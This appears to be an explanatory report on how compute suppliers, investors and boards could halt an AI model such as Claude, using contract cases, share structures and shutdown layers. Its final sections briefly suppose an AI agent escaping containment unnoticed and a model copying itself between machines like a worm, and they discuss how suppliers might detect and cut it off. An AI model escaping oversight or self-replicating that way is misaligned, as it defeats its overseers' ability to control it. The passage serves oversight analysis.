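- the balance of fairness between the two companies favoured it;
- the order would serve the public interest.

Courts in the western states also use a looser version of the test, under which a company with a serious but uncertain case can get an order if being denied it would hurt the company much more than granting it would hurt its opponent. Rothstein found that Parler failed this version too.

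Parler's main contract argument was that AWS had to give it 30 days to fix any breach, and one clause did provide for that. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend a customer that was in breach. The customer also had to ensure that its users followed AWS's acceptable use policy, which banned abusive or "otherwise objectionable" content.

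Those words are about as vague as "harm humanity", but Rothstein did not have to decide exactly what they covered, because Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke the policy. It acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Anthropic would surely deny that Claude had harmed humanity, so a judge would have to interpret that phrase.

Parler also argued that AWS's stated reason was a pretext for helping Twitter, whose users posted similar things. AWS answered in sworn statements that it did not yet host Twitter's feed and had never discussed Parler with Twitter. Parler had no evidence of a conspiracy, and Rothstein called this part of its case "faint and factually inaccurate speculation". A customer that suspects a hidden motive therefore needs evidence of it within days, before it can obtain the supplier's internal messages. Anthropic might have more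 evidence than Parler did, because Musk posts so much.

Parler said the shutdown threatened it with extinction. Rothstein accepted that such harm might be irreparable but made no finding, and noted that Parler had admitted damages could cover much of it. The public interest counted heavily against Parler. Rothstein would not make AWS host violent content two weeks after the riot, before Parler had a working system to control it.

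Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*, reported that Parler could keep pursuing its claims after the order but was relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* noted that Parler expected to be back online by the end of January, which would probably make its request for an injunction moot and prevent an appeal. The court acted quickly, holding a hearing three days after Parler sued, but it took ten days to rule, and Parler would have been offline for that time even if it had won.

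Anthropic might do better than Parler. It could have a strong claim if its contract, like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, did not make misuse a ground for termination. Anthropic buys compute from several companies, so it would struggle to show that losing SpaceX's chips would destroy it. But it could argue that it couldn't get replacements in time at any price. SpaceX has told the SEC that advanced AI compute was in short supply, which supports that argument.

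### What the customer could claim in damages

A customer that does not get an injunction can still sue for its losses. Anthropic's losses would include the extra cost of replacement chips and the profit from lost sales. Most cloud contracts limit these claims, usually by excluding lost profits and capping total damages.

A common cap on damages is the previous 12 months' fees. For a customer paying $1.25 billion a month, that would be $15 billion, so the cap would still allow large damages. Excluding lost profits would probably hurt Anthropic more. SpaceX and Anthropic have not disclosed what limits they agreed to.

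If a supplier wrongly ends a contract that it could have ended on notice, courts generally award losses only up to the earliest date it could lawfully have left. Cape Fear Advisors puts SpaceX's earliest exit at early April 2027 under one agreement and the end of May 2027 under the other, about four months and just under six months after 6 December 2026. Anthropic's claim would cover roughly those periods, even though the agreements run into 2029.

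New York courts will not let a supplier use a contractual limit on damages to escape liability for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, but a deliberate breach does not automatically count as wrongdoing. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned an insurer's project for its own financial reasons. The contract limited damages except for "willful acts". New York's highest court held that this phrase meant truly culpable conduct, not a breach motivated by financial self-interest, so the limit still applied. SpaceX might therefore be better protected if it took the chips because it wanted them than if Musk took them out of spite.

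Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the customer's loss, are rarely available for breach of contract alone. Contracts often exclude them, and courts have disagreed on whether that exclusion applies in cases of fraud. *SCOTX Rules Out Punitive Damages in Crane Plane Purchase Case* (Elliott, 2019) reports that the Texas Supreme Court denied punitive damages against an aircraft seller because of the purchase agreement, although the seller had concealed that an engine was used. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had earlier upheld punitive damages for fraud in a dispute over medical imaging equipment, despite contract language barring them.

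### Older cases on disabling software

Suppliers were switching off customers' computer systems long before cloud computing. In October 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon told Logisticon, a Californian software company, that it wanted to cancel a $1.2 million contract for warehouse software and would withhold payment until Logisticon fixed the bugs. A week later, Logisticon disabled the software. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), the shutdown closed two national distribution centres for three days and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon's president said that, as a small company, it had no other remedy.

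Logisticon had reached the software through the telephone connection that Revlon gave it for development and testing. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and reported Revlon's claim that it could not ship as much as $60 million in goods. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, put the delayed deliveries at $20 million. By either figure, the damage was over a hundred times the disputed bill. Revlon sued, but the companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether Logisticon had acted legally.

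Two courts ruled on similar shutdowns in 1991. In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co*, before the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Farrell, a farm-equipment dealer, had stopped paying the computer company ADP for software. ADP still owned the software, and the contract let it cancel the licence if Farrell defaulted. On 30 June 1987, ADP warned Farrell that it would cut off the service on 8 July unless it received payment, then cut it off when Farrell did not pay. ADP promptly turned the software back on once Farrell paid what it owed.

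Farrell accused ADP of extortion, trespass and several other wrongs. The judge rejected the claims about the shutdown because ADP had a contractual right to deactivate the software. The judge also held that ADP did not have to supply a "conversion tape" to help move data to a competitor's system, because it had never promised one. A model provider should therefore secure the right to copy out its weights in the contract, because a court may not add that right later.

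In *Clayton X-Ray*, the customer also owed money, but the supplier lost. Professional Systems had spent years trying to fix the software it sold to Clayton X-Ray, which supplied X-ray equipment to doctors and hospitals. While Clayton still owed about $11,600, Professional Systems' president sent an employee to install a lockout and describe it as program changes. On 31 October 1986, the lockout blocked Clayton from its files and displayed a message to call about its bill. Clayton regained access fairly quickly because it found a former Professional Systems employee who could unlock the system.

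A jury awarded Clayton $1,050 for conversion (wrongfully taking control of someone else's property) and $10,000 in punitive damages. It also awarded Clayton $60,000 because the system had not worked as promised, and ordered Clayton to pay $10,000 that it still owed. The appeals court upheld all of this. It held that Professional Systems had no legal right, "or any colorable legal right", to lock the system.

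The two cases differed mainly in that ADP had a written contractual right and used it openly after eight days' notice, whereas Professional Systems had no such right and tricked its way in.

A compute supplier is in a somewhat stronger position than either company because it owns the machines. Gitter argued that a software supplier might break federal computer-crime law if it used access meant for testing to disable a customer's system. SpaceX could cut power to its own computers without entering Anthropic's. But Anthropic's files would be on those machines, and SpaceX could face a claim like Clayton's if it refused to return them.

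### UCITA's limits on electronic self-help

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software licences that only Virginia and Maryland adopted, regulates "electronic self-help". This is when a supplier cancels a customer's licence and then electronically blocks the customer from using the software without first going to court.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a business customer must agree to the self-help term separately from the rest of the contract. The supplier must then give 45 days' notice to a person the customer has named, and explain the alleged breach. Suppliers may not use self-help at all in mass-market transactions. *Maryland Commercial Law Section 22-816* requires only 30 days' notice, but the customer must first get a chance to fix the breach.

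The notice gives the customer time to ask a judge to stop the shutdown before it happens, which Parler could not realistically do. One version of the model law allowed only 15 days. The ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, objected that this might be too short for the notice to reach the right lawyer and for a court to hold a hearing and rule.

UCITA also changes the rules on damages. Under the older law that Gitter described, a customer could not recover damages for business lost when a creditor repossessed goods, because the customer had caused the loss by not paying. Under both states' versions of UCITA, a customer can sometimes recover such losses after a wrongful shutdown, even if the contract excludes them, for example by showing that the supplier did not give the required notice.

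Even after proper notice, a supplier may not use self-help if it has reason to know that the shutdown will substantially harm public health or safety, or do grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects third parties. If hospitals relied on a model to read scans, for example, a supplier that wanted to shut it down because it was harming people would also have to consider whom the shutdown might harm.

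UCITA probably would not apply to the SpaceX agreements. Few contracts fall under it, and its self-help rules cover a supplier enforcing a cancelled licence, whereas SpaceX is letting a customer use its computers. The Maryland Code has a separate section on "discontinuing access", which is closer to what a cloud supplier does. The model law's version lets a supplier cut off access after a material breach, or whenever the contract allows it, without the self-help notice period. The self-help rules are still a useful pattern for a negotiated clause.

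### The same shutdown under two contracts

Suppose criminals use a model provider's AI to attack hospitals in several countries, and 60 patients die. The provider rents its chips under a three-year lease that the supplier cannot yet end for convenience.

In one version, the supplier may end the lease if an outside panel investigates, hears from the provider, and finds that the model substantially contributed to an attack that killed at least 50 people. The supplier must then give 30 days' notice, during which the provider may copy out its weights.

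A judge would probably refuse the provider's request to stop this shutdown. The judge could check the number of deaths and the panel's finding without having to define harm to humanity, and the panel's independence would make bad faith hard to prove. If the supplier cut the service on the tenth day, the provider would have a good claim, but probably only for the remaining 20 days. However, the AI could keep running during the panel's investigation and the notice period, possibly while the attacks continued.

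In the other version, the lease has no such clause, but the supplier's chief executive once posted that the company "reserves the right" to take its chips back from harmful AI. The supplier cuts the service on the night of the attacks. Unless the contract gives it another ground for doing so, such as a violation of the acceptable use policy, the supplier has probably breached the lease.

The provider could still have trouble getting the chips back quickly. If it had closed the criminals' accounts and fixed the weakness they used, a judge might well order the supplier to restore the service. If the attacks were continuing, the judge might leave the machines off, as Rothstein did with Parler. The supplier would then have stopped the AI on those machines during the attacks without any contractual right to. It would probably owe the provider damages, possibly billions of dollars on a lease the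 size of Anthropic's.

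## What investors can and cannot stop

A supplier can stop a model because it controls the machines. An investor in a model provider owns shares, which give it no access to the servers. To stop a model, the investor has to work through the people who run the company or through the company's need for money.

Investors can gain influence over a model provider through votes and board seats, vetoes over specified decisions, funding paid in stages, loans, technology licences, and the provider's promises to buy the investor's compute. Anthropic has used most of these arrangements and had to describe them when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

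### Votes and board seats

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. An investor with enough votes could elect directors who would order a model shut down. This could take days if the company's rules let a majority of shareholders act in writing, or months if they have to wait for a meeting. An investor with one of seven board seats hears about plans early and can argue against them, but cannot stop a model alone.

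Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which keep nearly all of this power away from outside investors.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
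| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects four. The founders' single share therefore decides those three seats, however public shareholders vote.

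Amazon and Google hold Class N stock. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Google bought about $10 billion of its stake alongside the public sale. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a total of $26.0 billion of Class N this way. They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting stock (Anthropic, 2026).

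Amazon also holds debt that it can convert into shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12%. It could have waived that cap for the public offering but chose not to. Converting all of the debt would raise its stake to 23.6%, according to prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reported. Amazon would then have a larger claim on Anthropic's profits but no more power to stop a model, because the new shares would have no vote either.

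A Class N share becomes Class A if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Even someone who bought both stakes could not outvote the founders, because all the Class A shares together never have more than 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes two exceptions. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their votes, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also lose their votes after 90 days with fewer than three of them at the company.

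After that, ordinary shareholders would have real power over the seats that the trust does not fill. But an investor could not replace the whole board at once because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it would divide into three groups serving three-year terms.

### Vetoes over listed decisions

Investors in private companies often negotiate a list of decisions that need their consent, such as selling the company or taking on a large debt. This veto takes effect immediately but normally applies only to new actions. An investor with a veto over model releases could block the next model while the current one kept running.

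Anthropic's investors once had limited power over some board decisions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), an earlier charter had a confidential list of matters that needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. On a seven-member board, 61% means five directors, so five others could overrule the investors' director. It is not known whether model releases were on the list. The preferred shareholders still had their seat in early October, but outside investors have had no seat since the public offering.

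The trust's right to advance warning comes closer to a veto. Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *loops* infers that this gives the trust time to stop the transfer through its directors.

### Who could order a Claude model withdrawn

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could withdraw a model at once. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. However, Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. Either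 could therefore block a future model in that situation.

The board could also order a withdrawal over Amodei's objection, and dismiss him if he refused. The trust cannot give that order itself, so it would have to persuade or replace the directors it elected, which would probably take days or weeks.

The trust's majority on the board also depends on filling its seats. When loops wrote on 7 October, one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the board had split three to three over withdrawing Claude, with the trust's directors in favour, he could have kept the model running.

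Anthropic created the trust because the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

Investors could previously amend the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of stockholders agreed, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which gives Amazon and Google no say in that decision.

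Outside shareholders can sue to make the trust follow its own rules, but only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. Amazon and Google own larger stakes, but their shares have no votes and so probably would not count. A successful lawsuit would only enforce the trust agreement, so the judge would have no reason to rule on whether Claude was dangerous.

Amodei or the board could order a Claude model withdrawn, and the trust could bring this about by changing the board, but no outside investor could do either. Sharma notes that it is less clear what would happen if management, the board and the trust disagreed.

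### Money paid in stages

Investors often promise a large sum and pay it in stages as the company meets conditions. Refusing a payment does not stop a model that is already running. It could delay or shrink the next model, but only months later, when the company ran short of money for chips.

According to Fortune (2026), Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo found that the milestones included revenue targets. Amazon promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later, with conditions involving the amount of computing capacity. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as it delivered chips and Anthropic put them to use.

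None of these disclosed conditions depends on whether Claude harms anyone. Google's could even discourage Anthropic from withdrawing a dangerous model that earned a lot of money, because Anthropic might then miss a revenue target and lose the next payment as well as the sales.

Such a loss would have hurt Anthropic much more in the past. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and about 55% of its revenue a year later. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Google's $10 billion purchase counted towards its conditional funding, which left another $10 billion. That remaining $10 billion is about 4% of Anthropic's estimated cash and expected proceeds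 combined.

Anthropic also has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. It can cover those 12 months without Google's last payment, but it will probably have to keep growing or raise more money to cover the rest. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute at the leading companies. A smaller model provider with one main backer would be in a much weaker position.

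### Loans and defaults

Lenders usually require covenants, which are promises such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or not selling important assets. If the borrower breaks one and does not fix it in time, the lender may declare a default and demand full repayment. A secured lender can also seize the assets the borrower pledged. If those were the chips running a model, or the model's weights, a default could halt the model within weeks. Filing for bankruptcy would slow this down, because US law normally then stops creditors from seizing the company's assets.

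Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic shows how a lender can earn more when a borrower is in trouble without shutting anything down. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but Rijo reports that those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million in the first year.

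If Broadcom stopped accepting notes, Anthropic would have to pay the rent in cash, which it can currently afford. Not paying at all would be more dangerous, because Broadcom owns the equipment and an owner can usually take leased equipment back. The roughly $1 billion of Anthropic shares that Broadcom bought in November don't give it this power, because they have no vote.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

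Microsoft cannot order OpenAI to withdraw a model, although it has invested in the company since 2019 and held about 27% of it after the October 2025 reorganisation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release.

Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models and products, and sells access to them through its own cloud, Azure. A licence like this can let an investor keep running a model after its developer wants it stopped. If OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT because it was dangerous, Microsoft might still be able to offer it to Azure customers. Whether OpenAI could make Microsoft stop would depend on terms that the companies have not published.

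The licence originally let OpenAI restrict Microsoft, the reverse of the right Musk claimed. It excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and could then deny Microsoft the new technology.

A lot of money for both Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a definition of AGI that people could dispute for years and only OpenAI could apply. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and they extended Microsoft's licence for models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they dropped the rest of the clause. Under the terms they announced, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can sell its products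 through any cloud, and its payments to Microsoft continue to 2030 regardless of technical progress.

"Harm humanity" is at least as hard to define as AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI's experience suggests that a supplier and a model provider would also come under pressure to hand the decision to outsiders or remove the clause.

### When the investor also supplies the compute

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The investors received shares and some rights to a portion of revenue. To varying degrees, they also gained rights to be consulted, to control some decisions, or to be the exclusive supplier of some services. The AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.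 FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder for AI companies to change suppliers and could give the investors sensitive technical and business information, but did not conclude that the companies had broken the law.

The amounts have grown much larger since then. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a further $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic and can expect to receive more than three and a half times as much in cloud fees.

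These commitments make leaving expensive for Anthropic, which would have to pay for both the capacity it abandoned and a replacement, but they do not themselves let an investor halt a model.

A company that is both an investor and a supplier can also use one role to strengthen the other. If Google delivered new chips six months late because it wanted them for Gemini, its own AI model, Anthropic would have less capacity to sell. Its revenue would grow more slowly, and it might miss a target it had to meet to receive more of Google's money. Anthropic could then be short of both compute and the money to buy it elsewhere. Google could cause both shortages only because it supplies the chips and has funding to withhold.

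There is no evidence that Google has done this, and Anthropic would have legal defences. Courts generally do not let a party benefit from a missed condition if it wrongfully caused the miss. But the delay would have to be wrongful, and a contract may give the supplier some freedom to decide who gets scarce chips. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud partners might put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested".

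Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. Customers who bought it there provided 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, as Lichtenberg reported from the prospectus. If its contract allowed it, a partner could quickly cut off some customers by no longer offering Claude, though the model would still be available from Anthropic.

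Google has also guaranteed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that a guarantee like this can give the guarantor rights to the capacity. If so, Google might end up with machines that Anthropic had rented from someone else.

A large shareholding also gives the supplier a reason not to shut down a model. If a sudden shutdown reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Google would lose about $15 billion on its shares, plus any lost cloud fees. Google and Amazon therefore have strong reasons to keep Claude running, even when they probably should not. They are more likely to use their leverage to bargain over prices or delivery dates than to stop a model.

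OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows how much leverage the combination can give. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, learned of it only shortly before the public did. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the people, the compute and the rights to continue the work itself. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

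The employees' threat to leave was probably decisive, but it was credible partly because Microsoft could give them jobs, chips and a licence to the technology they had built. Microsoft used its position to reverse a decision by the board responsible for OpenAI's safety mission.

### How British regulators judged control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined several of these partnerships to decide whether it could review them as mergers. Under British law, a company can gain enough control over another to count as a merger without holding a majority of the votes. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over the other company's policy. Above it are de facto control, where a company in practice decides that policy, and a controlling interest. The CMA looks at shares, board seats and whether one company depends on the other for money or supplies.

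In May 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's small investment in Mistral, a French model provider, did not give it material influence, even though Microsoft also supplied compute. The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic that September because Anthropic's business in Britain was too small to meet the tests for a review. In November 2024 it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

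The CMA reached a different view of Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, believing that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. OpenAI had recently become freer to buy compute from other suppliers, which counted against a finding of control.

Material influence is far less than the power to order a shutdown. Microsoft could affect OpenAI's commercial plans without being able to make it withdraw a model. The CMA's finding about Google is partly out of date because Anthropic has since promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for compute. Google's shares still have no vote, but a new inquiry would have to examine much more closely how well Anthropic could manage without Google.

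## What withdrawing compute stops and what it leaves running

Unlike an investor, a compute supplier can switch machines off directly, but only its own, and Claude runs on machines belonging to several companies.

People use "kill switch" for at least four actions. A supplier can cut a model provider's capacity by taking away chips, regardless of what is running on them. A model provider can stop one model everywhere, for example by withdrawing a version of Claude from all its products. It can also stop one customer's use by closing an account. Finally, somebody might try to stop a copied model, such as one that was stolen or that an AI agent moved to other machines without permission. No single company can reliably do that, because the copy could be running on anyone's chips.

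SpaceX's right to reclaim its compute would only reduce Anthropic's capacity. Suppose a gang used Claude to write malware and SpaceX shut down its Memphis data centres to stop it. Anthropic's systems might answer the gang's next request from an Amazon data centre while innocent users waited for a reply. Closing the gang's accounts would work much better, and Anthropic could do that without SpaceX.

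### Who can act at each layer

*AI Kill Switches* (2026) sorts shutdown mechanisms by the layer of technology they act on. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as a guide for policymakers. Each layer has "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown and are not necessarily the AI's developer.

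The actions in the table below are CSET's examples. The other columns apply them to a model like Claude. A harness is the software around a model that lets it take actions such as running commands or editing files, and an API is the connection other programs use to send requests to the model.

| Layer | Possible action | Who can act | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip or a whole data centre | Compute supplier | Copies of the model in other data centres |
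| Network | Block one internet address or many | Data-centre operator or internet provider | The model, and users who connect from other addresses |
| API | Restrict access to the model | Model provider, or a cloud company that resells the model | Copies of the weights outside their control |
| Harness | Block the harness | The company that makes or runs it | The model, and any other harness connected to it |

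A criminal using a commercial model is a fairly easy case, because action at any one of these layers might be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues think an AI agent that had escaped from a contained environment without its operator noticing would be harder to stop. Companies might have to coordinate several broad actions, and broader actions disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

Before ordering any shutdown, someone has to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, and who can take that action. SpaceX would know who controls the machines in Memphis, but it might not know whether the incident was coming from those machines.

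Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought a local cut-off was easy. "You literally unplug a cable," he is quoted as saying in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* He called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do", but believed local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building a switch into every data-centre chip. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working without one. This could also stop a stolen model, but not if it ran on older chips that lack the switch.

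None of these actions reverses what an AI has already done. If Claude had helped a criminal write malware, the malware would keep running on victims' computers after every copy of Claude had stopped.

### SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic has not disclosed how its capacity divides between suppliers, but its accounts and SpaceX's for July to September 2026 allow an estimate. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic spent $9,863 million on compute and infrastructure in those three months, and SpaceX received $5,028 million from the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That is 51% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

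SpaceX's share of the actual capacity was probably smaller, because its compute costs more. SpaceX probably provided most or all of Anthropic's short-term compute that quarter, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not say how much more, so two rows of the table show possible cases, dividing SpaceX's fees by 1.5 or 2 to show what the same capacity would have cost from other suppliers.

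| What the estimate measures | SpaceX | Other suppliers | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, third quarter of 2026 | $5.0bn | $4.8bn | 51% |
| Capacity that quarter, if SpaceX charges 1.5 times as much | $3.4bn | $4.8bn | 41% |
| Capacity that quarter, if SpaceX charges twice as much | $2.5bn | $4.8bn | 34% |
| Quarterly spending at SpaceX's full fee, with other spending unchanged | $9.3bn | $4.8bn | 66% |
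| Spending in the year to September 2027, at SpaceX's full fee | $37.2bn | $45.8bn | 45% |

SpaceX therefore probably provided between a third and a half of Anthropic's computing capacity in the third quarter. The estimate could be wrong if Bloomberg misidentified the customer, if the two companies recorded the same services in different months, or if much of Anthropic's total spending went to things other than renting chips.

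The share may be higher in December 2026, when Anthropic expected to start paying the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month. But the 66% figure is probably too high, because other suppliers are also delivering more. The last row is based on the $45.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay those suppliers under firm commitments in the year to September 2027, and on the assumption that neither Anthropic nor SpaceX ends their deal during that year.

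SpaceX's share should fall further if Anthropic's other projects go to plan. InterCapital, an investment site, lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031. Colossus 1 has a little over 0.3 gigawatts.

### A reclaim step by step

If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice, Anthropic could avoid starting long jobs in Memphis, copy its files out and look for other chips. If SpaceX acted without notice, its staff could disable Anthropic's logins, disconnect the data centres from the internet or turn off the machines. Claude would stop running there within minutes.

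Every job on those chips would fail. Someone chatting with Claude would see an error message and could try again. An agent several hours into a programming task might lose all its work, unless the software running it had been saving that work somewhere else. Training runs have some protection because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. Anthropic would lose only the work since the last checkpoint if it kept its checkpoints outside Memphis, but if it kept them only in Memphis, it could be without weeks of training until SpaceX returned the files.

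The finished Claude models would survive, because the other clouds that sell Claude must have copies of the weights. Anthropic would presumably still own the copies in Memphis too. Google keeps ownership of its models under its SpaceX lease, but SpaceX has not disclosed whether Anthropic's contract has the same term.

Anthropic would then move its customers' requests to other suppliers. The chips in Memphis are Nvidia GPUs, while Google and Amazon also supply chips of their own design, and a program written for one kind of chip may need to be adapted to run well on another. Anthropic has already done much of this adaptation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the company's "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns jobs to particular chips and suppliers. The software took years to build, and Anthropic told investors that it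 reduces the company's dependence on any one supplier.

Anthropic might not have enough chips left for all its work, so it would have to ration them. Suppose it uses 60% of its capacity to serve customers and 40% to develop new models, and SpaceX's chips in Memphis provide 40% of that capacity. If all the chips were interchangeable, Anthropic could lose the Memphis chips, pause development and still serve every customer. If SpaceX provided 60%, Anthropic would have to turn away a third of its customers' work even after pausing all development.

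Anthropic does not publish how it divides its capacity, chips are not perfectly interchangeable, and demand peaks during working hours. After a reclaim, Anthropic would probably have to tighten customers' usage limits, reversing the increase it made when it first leased Colossus 1. But it has strong reasons to protect paying customers, so a reclaim meant to stop a harmful model already in use might do more to delay the next model than to stop that one.

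To recover, Anthropic would need to find new chips. By Sean's count, it had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, so it could afford them. But about $213.8 billion of its future purchases are in deals that one side may still be able to end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or finding a site. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the SpaceX deal could therefore end before much of the replacement capacity arrives.

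PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. This included paying for spare capacity, reorganising its software and giving customers slower replies. The fee was then $1.25 billion a month. If the cost has grown in proportion to the fee, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic and Claude would both survive a cost that large.

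### What a supplier can see

A supplier can learn a lot about a customer's work without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer has, and it can measure how heavily they are used, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Training keeps all the chips steadily busy and exchanging data, while inference runs on smaller groups of chips that work separately, and its load rises and falls with the number of people using the model.

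The supplier can also estimate how much computation a job has used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would do about 10<sup>26</sup> operations if they ran at 40% of that speed for 30 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues used the order as a case study of how suppliers could help enforce AI rules.

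A supplier can learn almost nothing from these measurements about whether a model is causing harm. The chips do much the same calculations when Claude explains chemistry to a student as when it helps someone make a chemical weapon. The supplier could fairly easily monitor a clause that let it act when a customer trained a model above a certain size. But a clause about harm to humanity would depend on what the model wrote and what people did with it, and the supplier would see neither.

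Heim and colleagues mention an exception, an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. A supplier might notice a sudden increase in attempts to connect to other computers, and could disconnect the machines responsible without knowing why the model was doing it.

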